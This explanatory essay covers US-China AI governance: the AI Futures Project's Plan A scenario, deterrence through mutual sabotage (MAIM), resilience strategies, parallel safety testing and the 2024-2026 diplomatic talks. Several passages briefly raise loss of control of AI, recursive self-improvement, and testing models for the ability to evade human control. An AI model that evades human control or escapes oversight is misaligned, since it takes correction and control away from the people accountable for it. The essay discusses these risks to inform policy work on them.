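The AI Futures Project favors slowing AI development and managing it jointly. Its earlier scenario, AI 2027, ended in disaster and was read by Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026 the project published a sequel, Plan A, about how governments could avoid that ending. The announcement of the project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

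In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander explains the politics of a scenario he helped write. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI advances convinces the US government that it is losing control of events. Its analysts warn that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it, so the president proposes joint regulation to Beijing. Alexander and his co-authors assume an unusually wise American government, but they try to make China act as it plausibly would. They think China would agree because it also fears moving too fast, and because it is behind, so an "enforced tie" would improve its position.

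The agreement that hardlyworking1 describes in *Executive summary* begins with both countries declaring their computing infrastructure and the whole world halting the training of new models. Training resumes under shared rules after long negotiations. Each government then regulates its own companies, and the other can check what those companies are doing. Existing companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep building and selling AI, but under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work on making more powerful AI safe.

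The ceiling rises because the authors don't expect the agreement to last for ever. Alexander points to the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades but broke down over the war in Ukraine, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Better chips and methods would also make dangerous AI cheaper to train, until a university laboratory could do it and inspectors couldn't find every project. A fifty-year halt might therefore collapse before anyone had made use of it. MIRI's treaty faces the same problem, and it bans research partly to slow the fall in training costs.

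A slowdown could also make a later race more dangerous, because countries would go on building data centres while the agreement held. If it then failed, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects that they would race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before the agreement, and so reach superintelligence much faster. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he explains that the remedy is to make sure the parties can destroy the data centres built after the deal if it breaks down, so that everyone returns to roughly where they started. One way is to put new Chinese data centres in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia, where each side could disable the other's without attacking its territory. This is called mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

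Plan A also tries to stop economic growth from upsetting the balance. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. If they began equal, the American economy would be about nine times larger after ten years, and the United States could overwhelm China without building any forbidden AI. The plan therefore has the countries confine AI-driven growth to zones that all of them monitor, and limit it to one doubling a year.

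Under a deal, the United States would no longer have to fear that China would overtake it while it was being careful, and its president would gain some control over companies that might otherwise become more powerful than the state. Kokotajlo thinks this concern about power is reason enough for Americans to want a deal, because a president might be able to use superintelligence to become a dictator, which nuclear weapons do not make possible. China would get time and published research to help it catch up. Both countries would keep most of the commercial benefits that the MIRI draft gives up.

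In a discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project said that a much stricter and longer ban, which it calls Plan S, might be even better than the plan the scenario describes.

### The authors' own odds

Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites a range of 3 to 15 percent from individual authors in the document. He adds that their own analysis finds a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Together, the figures Friedman cites imply about a 2 to 8 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it in working order for a decade.

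Even if governments adopted it, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. That changes the earlier calculation. If joint restraint is worth 4 when it goes well and minus 5 when it ends in catastrophe, a 15 percent risk reduces its value to 2.65. Racing alone is then worse only if its own risk of catastrophe is above 23.5 percent. Kokotajlo puts that risk well above the threshold, because he thinks a loss of control is more likely than not under present conditions. Someone who accepts the survey figure of 10 percent for racing would prefer the agreement only if they thought it much safer than Kokotajlo does.

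A plan that is unlikely to be adopted can still be likely to work if it is. Even a plan with a 5 percent chance of adoption could be worth preparing if the preparation takes few resources and the alternatives are worse. But a government would be mistaken to base its other decisions on the expectation that the plan will be adopted.

### Whether leaders will believe the risk

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion applies to governments that are rational and informed enough to know that superintelligence could bring a decisive advantage. They argue that the assumptions behind the race make a loss of control more likely and more damaging, but they take no position on how likely it is. A president could accept that argument and still put the risk at 3 percent, and their argument would not show that he was irrational.

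He might also not believe in superintelligence. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks it is probably coming soon, but says that people who disagree should reject Plan A outright. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the scenario requires politicians to adopt the AI safety community's whole worldview by 2028, including the link between superintelligence and China, and that this sounds absurd to an ordinary presidential candidate. A series of alarming advances might persuade politicians, as it does in the scenario. But the alarm could just as well lead to narrow rules against particular dangers, or to a government takeover of the companies. The same reader thought that promising a takeover would beat any other proposal on the campaign trail.

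Friedman argues that the plan attributes Chinese leaders' disagreement to ignorance of the stakes. He thinks they might understand the stakes and still prefer weaker AI of their own to a stronger international system that opened their research to foreigners, limited their armed forces and loosened the Communist Party's control.

They might also doubt that they are losing. China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity supply and many other technologies, and a lag of some months in AI models may not look like approaching defeat. The plan acknowledges that China would have much less reason to sign if it caught up or saw no danger in its lag. It adds that the United States would then have more reason to sign, since a country that is falling behind gains most from a tie. That is fair, but it means the two governments' interest in a deal may move in opposite directions. The best time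 for an agreement might be when both sides fear losing and neither can be sure of being ahead.

### What the leader gives up

Friedman's central objection is that two states can share an interest without finding a bargain both would accept. Washington and Beijing may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who gains from the slowdown. Plan A attracts China by offering it American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal preserved a large American lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment.

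The symmetrical tables in the first section do not show this problem. Suppose Washington values the present race at 3.5, because of the lead it expects to have, and an enforced tie at 3. It will reject the tie however good the inspections are. China might gain enormously from the deal, but that would help only if China could offer the United States something in return.

Kokotajlo replies that the lead is worth less than Washington thinks. He compares the deal to nuclear non-proliferation, in which the leading power also restrained itself to get an agreement. But nuclear weapons hardly ever endanger the country that owns them, while he expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous to its developer. If he is right, the United States would be giving up something likely to destroy it, and the present race would be worth far less than 3.5. The objection about unequal concessions is therefore partly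 the earlier disagreement about risk. It remains strong for anyone who thinks the risk is moderate, which probably includes most officials who would have to approve a deal.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to follow if the United States and China lead. Friedman replies that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and leverage, and would ask for security guarantees, exemptions or money. He adds that Canada and Mongolia, as sovereign countries, might not want to host another power's data centres so that the centres could be destroyed in a crisis.

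### Whether a deal would be worth keeping

Good inspections can reveal violations, but as Friedman argues, they can't give a state a reason to stay in an agreement. A president who thought the risk of losing control was 20 percent might sign. A successor who put it at 5 percent would face a prisoner's dilemma and want to leave, even if inspectors had never found a violation. The American system makes withdrawal harder to prevent, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear the companies' claims and the Senate must consent to a formal treaty. Friedman thinks Plan A assumes that the United States can command industry as China does, and that China is as open to outside scrutiny as the United States.

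Plan A's threat to destroy data centres is meant to keep such a successor in the agreement, since a country that left would lose much of its computing power. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. Destroying data centres may be more effective than an ordinary penalty, because it would remove the means of racing as well as punish the attempt. But Friedman warns that valuable data centres left deliberately vulnerable could tempt a government to strike first or to act on a false alarm.

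The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because the two sides might disagree about what counts as a breach of Plan A. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know what it means, but a breach might be a training method that some experts considered reckless and others thought harmless. A government could also threaten the data centres in a dispute over something else, such as trade. The country whose economy depended less on AI chips would suffer less if both sides carried out the threat, and might use that as leverage.

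These dangers would matter less if the two governments had an agreed way to settle disputes before anyone used the switch. Plan A has almost no such procedure. In its scenario, countries judge whether a practice is safe by majority opinion weighted by bargaining power, so in practice Washington and Beijing would have to argue out each dispute. A fixed procedure is hard to design because two members can deadlock and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote. The MIRI council could deadlock too, since it begins with the same two members.

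Plan A's reply is that the details were left open deliberately, after debate about how much structure to include. It holds that even a loose arrangement, with each side able to see the other's research and destroy its new data centres, would be much better than the present race, and it is open to a better design. Kokotajlo expects the deal to work less like a treaty than like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. The Americans and Soviets spied on each other throughout that war and still coordinated their efforts. But they shared an enemy whose existence nobody doubted, and their alliance fell apart soon after they defeated it.

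Friedman would start much smaller, with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side could reverse, and outside arbitration. He also wants notice periods for withdrawal and domestic laws that would survive a change of president. This is close to Jervis's advice to divide a large bargain into small ones, and it requires much less of leaders who are unsure about the risk. But small steps take time, and Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more chips will spread and the more likely AI is to begin improving itself rapidly, either of which could make a halt impossible to verify. A government that expects superintelligence around 2030 has little time to build trust this way, though there is little reason to attempt anything larger if it is expected decades later.

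## The view that stability does not depend on an agreement

Treaties take time to negotiate, and the ambitious ones need leaders who already fear superintelligence. Some analysts have therefore looked for ways the United States and China could avoid disaster without a treaty. They suggest that fear of sabotage could hold both states back, or that each could make itself hard to hurt, or make its own AI safe for its own reasons. Which of these would work depends largely on how suddenly AI changes the balance of power.

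### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that saw its rival close to superintelligence would want to disable the project, whether it feared that the rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage or lose control of the AI. A government that expects this response therefore has less reason to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument and answer its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

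Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja find the threat credible because the largest AI projects are hard to hide and, for now, poorly protected. They also think the threat will exist whatever anyone recommends, since intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. To make the threat orderly, they want governments to say what kinds of work they would not tolerate, use mild measures before severe ones, keep talking throughout, and eventually let each other inspect data centres.

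The invented payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma show what such a threat has to achieve. Racing alone pays 5 and joint restraint pays 4. Let *q* be the chance that the rival disables the project, and suppose that a state with a disabled project gets 1. Racing alone is then worth:

5 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 5 − 4*q*

The expected payoff from racing alone falls below 4 once *q*, the chance that sabotage works, exceeds one quarter, so even an unreliable threat could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. But critics at RAND, an American research institute, object that a state whose project is disabled loses little more than it would have given up by stopping. If they are right, the disabled state gets 4 instead of 1, and racing alone is worth 5 − *q*, which is more than 4 unless the sabotage is certain to work.

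Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend time and money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it might choose safer methods if its rivals threatened only the most dangerous ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect deterrence to delay advanced AI, though not to halt it for good. They like that both sides would slow down but warn that the arrangement could become dangerously unstable. If projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike.

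### Where to draw the line

A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation, and *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) names this clear red line as one reason nuclear deterrence works. Critics of MAIM doubt that AI development has an equivalent. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion, which is AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves. Both authors consider it the most plausible route to AI dominance and also a plausible route to losing control.

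This line is easier to state than to observe. Rendall and colleagues suggest that its early stages may already have begun, because AI coding agents now do so much engineering. There may be no particular day when AI goes from helping with the work to taking it over. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether red lines would be effective, and even supporters saw problems. One explained that the more concrete a line is, the less it relates to the danger that prompted it.

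Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. However, a vague line would be much harder to enforce in AI development, because a company could hand its research over to AI without outsiders noticing, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout.

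In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, a co-author of the institute's draft treaty, concludes that the proposal falls short of the usual conditions for deterrence. One of his objections is that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections the recursion takes months to years.

MAIM therefore depends on AI improving fast enough for one project to threaten a rival's survival, but slowly enough for the rival to notice and act. Evidence that automated research could reach superintelligence in a few weeks would count heavily against it. So would the lack of any reaction to a state openly automating its AI research, because Hendrycks and Khoja predict that no superpower would stand by.

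### Absorbing gradual change

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, was one of the critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answered. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, published in February 2026, offers an alternative based on a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps over a fairly long period. He also expects it to be uneven, with AI far ahead of people in some fields but not in others. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, may be too complex and too subject to chance for more intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even when AI makes a discovery, people still have to validate it and build factories. If he is right, there will be no single moment at which either state could impose its will on the other.

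James Fearon supports part of this forecast in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a disarming strike on a nuclear power would need an enormous number of things to go right the first time, and that nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can also randomise its plans, use decoys, or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Fearon concludes that a state with no advanced AI would still be too dangerous to invade if it could destroy some of the attacker's cities. However, his argument covers only conquest by another state, and he says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own.

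Mazarr thinks MAIM would make a gradual transition more dangerous than it needs to be. Because there is no obvious threshold for an attack, each government would watch the other's laboratories with growing suspicion, and its intelligence about them would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. He also doubts that either country could hit the other's hundreds of domestic AI-related sites without using nuclear weapons. That objection is strong against an attempt to cripple a whole national programme, but disabling one leading project might require a much smaller attack.

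His deepest objection is that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Peace then rested on secure retaliation, which left neither side anything to gain by striking first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the point in a formula. Let π be the chance that a surprise attack destroys the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them, *D* the damage from retaliation if the attack fails, and *I* the cost of making the attempt. Attacking pays only if the prize is worth more than:

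(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. If a surprise attack has a 90 percent chance of success, the prize has to be worth more than about 12 to justify the attack. At 50 percent it has to be worth more than 102, and at 10 percent more than 910. Each superpower could therefore make war less attractive by hiding and protecting its own weapons. Under MAIM, however, each has to leave its AI projects exposed and stay ready to attack the other's.

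Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and they need it to last only some years, until the states can move to a system with better verification. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it means that the long nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would be stable. The Iranian comparison is not very reassuring either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

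### What resilience involves

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The two countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They could also coordinate against dangers they share, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and show restraint in how they used new AI capabilities.
- **Intelligence.** The United States would learn as much as possible about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and would watch for misuse and loss of control.
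- **Staying level.** It would keep investing in AI, and in the economic and social conditions for using it, so as never to fall decisively behind.
- **Resilience.** It would disperse and protect its AI systems, keep the ability to retaliate, improve cybersecurity, and prepare infrastructure and the public to cope with disruption.

He emphasises the last part most because he expects a series of separate emergencies, such as a homemade pathogen or an attack on a power grid, rather than one sudden transfer of power. In February he thought the first might come within months. The break-in at Hugging Face in July fits that prediction, and better defences would have been more useful against it than a threat to bomb data centres.

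Others at RAND have developed similar ideas. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to survive the arrival of AGI whatever course it takes, without trying to win the race or slow it. RAND published an argument in July 2026 that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI might still pull ahead afterwards if it copes better with accidents. Losing the sprint would then be less frightening. In the trust dilemma, a state that restrains alone gets 0 and a state in a joint race gets 2. If resilience raised the payoff for restraining alone above 2, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

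Resilience has drawbacks, though. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, points out that a state pays for most defences in advance, and that an attacker can target whatever remains unprotected. "Staying level" is also hard to distinguish from racing when both countries do it, especially if they disagree about who is ahead. And Mazarr admits that promises not to attack would do little by themselves, because the two governments trust each other so little.

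Mazarr's plan also conflicts with MAIM, which could be dangerous if one country adopted his plan and the other adopted MAIM. He recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities to discourage a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja would see a rival that hardened its project and refused to negotiate as confirming its belligerent intentions. A country that followed Mazarr's advice out of fear could therefore convince its rival that it was preparing to dominate the world.

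### Whether a slow transition is a calm one

A gradual transition to AI, which Mazarr expects, would not necessarily be peaceful. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which neither state knows what the other can do, because uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed is the danger because it rewards companies and countries for neglecting safety and leaves little time to write careful rules.

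Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency. A fast, secret race would leave each side just as uncertain and give it less time to correct its mistakes. Brundage's worry would also apply to a slow race if the competitors stayed close. Mazarr tries to deal with the uncertainty through better intelligence, but it is easier to learn what a rival has built than what it means to do with it.

So far there is some evidence for Mueller's optimism. When he wrote, American officials assumed that their country was ahead and would stay ahead. According to most reports he had seen, Chinese experts expected a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy mattered as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then copy their work and put it to better use. A government with that plan would prefer spying on American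 laboratories to attacking them.

Mazarr says the situation would change if a single, profound threshold made one or both sides face the possibility of strategic defeat. Rapid progress in every field at once, from weapons design to manufacturing, would also weaken his view. Amodei's claim that AI has improved much faster since the summer of 2026 is a reason for some doubt about Mazarr's argument, but progress can speed up without reaching such a threshold. Mazarr also accepts that leaders who wrongly expected a sudden advantage might still act rashly.

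### Making AI safe at home

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) doubts that the two governments could reach a binding agreement with real force at present. But Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, argues that each has its own reasons to prevent an AI catastrophe, whatever the other does. He calls this "AI safety in parallel" and thinks the most important decisions will be made inside each country.

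The two countries could still benefit from sharing methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Some of these methods might also help the other side build more capable AI, so Sheehan would choose carefully which ones to share. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. China could also share what it has learned from regulating AI, including from requiring models to be registered and tested, although he thinks much of its system would be unacceptable in the United States.

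The other benefit is awareness, since a government that knows nothing about its rival's safeguards will tend to assume there are none. Sheehan thinks a long technical conversation could show American officials whether their Chinese counterparts had thought hard about a risk, even though he does not expect them to believe a Chinese promise to take it seriously. That would give them confidence in the other side's understanding, if not in its intentions. He would keep chip exports out of the discussion, because he thinks a country that improves safety only as a concession will do it badly.

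China's record gives this account some support. Over four years it has introduced the world's most detailed AI regulations, and Sheehan judges that they have not dramatically slowed innovation. But the early rules were mainly meant to control information online, so they are stronger evidence that Beijing will regulate AI for its own purposes than that it will guard against a global catastrophe.

Self-interest also gives countries too little reason to prevent harm that would cross borders. Suppose a safeguard costs a country $3 billion and prevents $2 billion of harm at home and $2 billion abroad. A country that adopts it alone loses $1 billion, so neither will, even though each would gain $1 billion if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, and sharing test methods does not solve it. Parallel safety works best for measures that are worth adopting for their domestic benefits alone,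 such as preventing an AI system from damaging its own country's infrastructure. It works worst for slowing down, because much of the benefit goes to other countries.

Sheehan does not forecast how fast AI will improve, but his plan assumes that researchers will have time to develop, compare and use tests before the next generation of models makes those tests obsolete. His argument would be weaker if a government showed in these talks that it understood a danger well and then ignored it to keep up with its rival. It would also be weaker if Chinese officials used the talks only to bargain over chips, in which case he says the Americans should walk away. He acknowledges that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

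### If one side jumps ahead

Suppose one country automates its AI research and turns a lead of several months into superintelligence within a few weeks. Deterrence would fail if the rival found out too late to respond, and might fail more violently, through a preventive war, if the rival found out partway through. Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that either state would start such a war under ordinary conditions, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

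Resilience would also be severely strained, because Mazarr designed it for threats that arrive separately. If Fearon is right, the state left behind could still deter an invasion with its nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* instead assumes that a leading state that controls AGI would dominate its rival in every domain, and that both would be ruined if the leading state lost control. A state that waits in a nuclear standoff survives, but in this model waiting is not safe, and the threat of retaliation no longer keeps the other side from moving first.

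Parallel safety work would probably be too slow. Researchers would have written their tests for weaker systems, and the leading government might decide it was better off finishing before anyone could stop it. Knowing how carefully the leader had tested its earlier models would do little to reassure the other government.

Nobody knows how likely such a jump is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the participants thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. That would be much faster than Mazarr's forecast suggests, but five years is still much longer than a few weeks.

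If recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a warning, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments could use inspections to enforce an earlier limit with a wider margin of safety. But a state cannot inspect its rival's data centres without the rival's consent, so this would require much of the agreement that deterrence was supposed to replace.

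## Beijing's position and the talks with Washington

Nobody can inspect Chinese data centres or arrange a joint slowdown without Beijing's consent. Chinese officials say that AI must stay under human control and that every country should have a say in how the world governs it. They object to American measures that hold China back and have not said publicly on what terms China would slow down. American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI since 2024. By late November 2026 they had agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents and, by the American account, to keep people in charge of military decisions. Neither commitment limits what companies in either country may build.

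### Officials, newspapers and scholars

Chinese Foreign Ministry statements and the government's summaries of leaders' meetings (readouts) use official wording. State newspapers such as the Global Times and China Daily follow the Communist Party's line, but their writers can be blunter than diplomats. Scholars at institutes such as Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy may advise officials and meet foreign counterparts, but they can't commit the government to anything.

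The tone of Global Times articles on AI can vary widely. In June 2026 the newspaper ran an article under a headline about whether the United States would "continue to build walls or learn". A month later, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (Global Times, 2026) reported a much milder statement from Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian, who said China was willing to work with the United States to carry out what the two presidents had agreed on AI.

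The experts Qi interviewed for the Global Times thought both American camps wanted to contain China. As evidence of Beijing's position, their comments fall somewhere between the scholars' views and the newspaper's own. They show which arguments Beijing is content to see in print, but they are not a government position.

### Human control and equal rights

Xi Jinping announced the Chinese government's basic position in October 2023 as the Global AI Governance Initiative. China calls for AI to remain under human control and for all countries to have an equal right to develop and use it, whatever their size or political system. It opposes groups of countries that obstruct others' AI development, and it opposes coercive measures that disrupt the supply of technology.

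Chinese officials still say nearly the same things. In September 2026, according to the Chinese readout, Xi told Trump that their countries could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

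The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in July 2025, turns the principles into 13 groups of measures. Most would spread AI, for example through more digital infrastructure, open-source software and help for poorer countries. One group covers safety, including risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats and emergencies. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee revised its AI Safety Governance Framework and added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles.

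None of these documents calls for slower AI development. A government can support testing and emergency planning while wanting the most capable models as soon as possible. "Human control" is also vague, and in China it can easily extend to state control over the information AI gives the public, which was the main concern of the country's early AI rules. But Beijing has accepted in writing that people could lose control of AI, so it would struggle to dismiss a proposal about that danger as an American invention.

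The demand for openness serves China's interests because it would rule out chip controls aimed at one country. It also helps China win friends abroad. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI while it talked to Washington. Yet China's commitments to openness and to open-source AI could both get in the way of restraint. A private bargain between the two leading powers over the speed of AI development would be the kind of exclusive arrangement China says it opposes. And once a company has released a model for anyone to download and modify, no government can withdraw it.

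### Whether Beijing would slow down

Amodei proposed that US companies slow down while Washington tightened chip controls. China's Foreign Ministry responded on 14 September, two days after he published his essay, and KPBS reported that Beijing had criticized a call to curb Chinese AI. The Chinese objection is that such a plan would slow US companies temporarily but hold China back for as long as the controls lasted. Commentators in state media call this containment.

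Amodei could reply that the chip controls make an American slowdown safe, since without them China might take the lead. Both arguments can be right, because the controls that reassure Washington also give Beijing a reason to doubt that the slowdown is meant to reduce a shared danger.

China's rejection of Amodei's plan is therefore weak evidence about whether it would accept a fairer one. In the trust dilemma, joint restraint is worth 4 to China and a joint race is worth 2. If Beijing thinks that slowing down under tighter chip controls would be worth only 1, because China would fall further behind, it would prefer racing to accepting Amodei's terms, but would still prefer an equal pause to racing. If China instead had the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, it would also reject Amodei's terms, so Americans cannot tell from the rejection alone which payoffs China has.

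A statement of terms would be more informative, but the Chinese documents and statements described here contain none. Beijing has not said, for instance, that it would accept a limit on training if the United States accepted the same limit, or that it would slow down if Washington lifted the chip controls. Beijing may not want to slow down, or it may be withholding its terms as an ordinary bargaining tactic, since a government that states its terms early tends to get less. It also has had no official American offer to answer, because Trump himself rejects a slowdown.

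If Beijing did offer terms, they could indicate whether it meant to restrain itself. A demand to lift chip controls first would reveal little, because China would benefit from that either way. An offer to stop at a stated capability, with foreign inspectors present, would be harder to explain as a way of catching up.

### The first talks, in Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks the previous November. The White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

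Biden and Xi made more progress on a narrower question. When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It concerned one identifiable decision and required them to give up very little, since neither government was known to want an AI to launch its missiles. It provided no way to check compliance and did not restrict the AI either country could build, including AI that advises the people who make the decision.

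### The Beijing and Washington summits

Under Trump, the Treasury took charge of the talks, which cover AI alongside tariffs and farm exports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China. The two delegations discussed guardrails at the Beijing summit in May 2026, where Bessent announced that they would set up a protocol on best practices (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

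Bessent and He met again in New York the weekend before the Washington summit. According to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026), the Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". The Chinese account was less detailed. A report from the state news agency Xinhua, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", a phrase Chinese officials use for many kinds of talks.

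Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The next night the White House published two results on AI: a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, which was to meet again by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The Chinese Foreign Ministry described the same two results, but the governments differed over the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use its term "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, referred to the "China-US AI Dialogue". The difference has little practical importance, but it shows that each government writes its own account of what the two have agreed. Beijing also presented the dialogue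 as a way to advance AI rather than slow it, according to the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent described his hopes for the next summit, in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

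Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, with Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio seated beside Trump. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese readout, both sides promised greater cooperation on AI but neither announced a breakthrough.

The leaders therefore discussed AI in November, but it is unclear whether the new dialogue held its own session. News reports from Shenzhen mention no separate AI delegations or exchange of testing methods. The trade talks are better documented. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade, which the two presidents agreed to create in May, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) then reported a two-day meeting of the board's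 agriculture group in Beijing. Officials may prefer to discuss AI in private, but their trade working groups already meet on announced dates.

Most of what the public knows about the AI discussion comes from what American officials said afterwards. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put the understanding into a written statement.

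Bessent also described it in two different ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version could cover a drone's choice of a single target, while the second might cover only the start of a large operation and leave each country free to automate the fighting that followed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments must still decide how much human participation is enough. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve each target an AI recommends is involved, but has no time to check the recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in the VOA report that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people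 must make.

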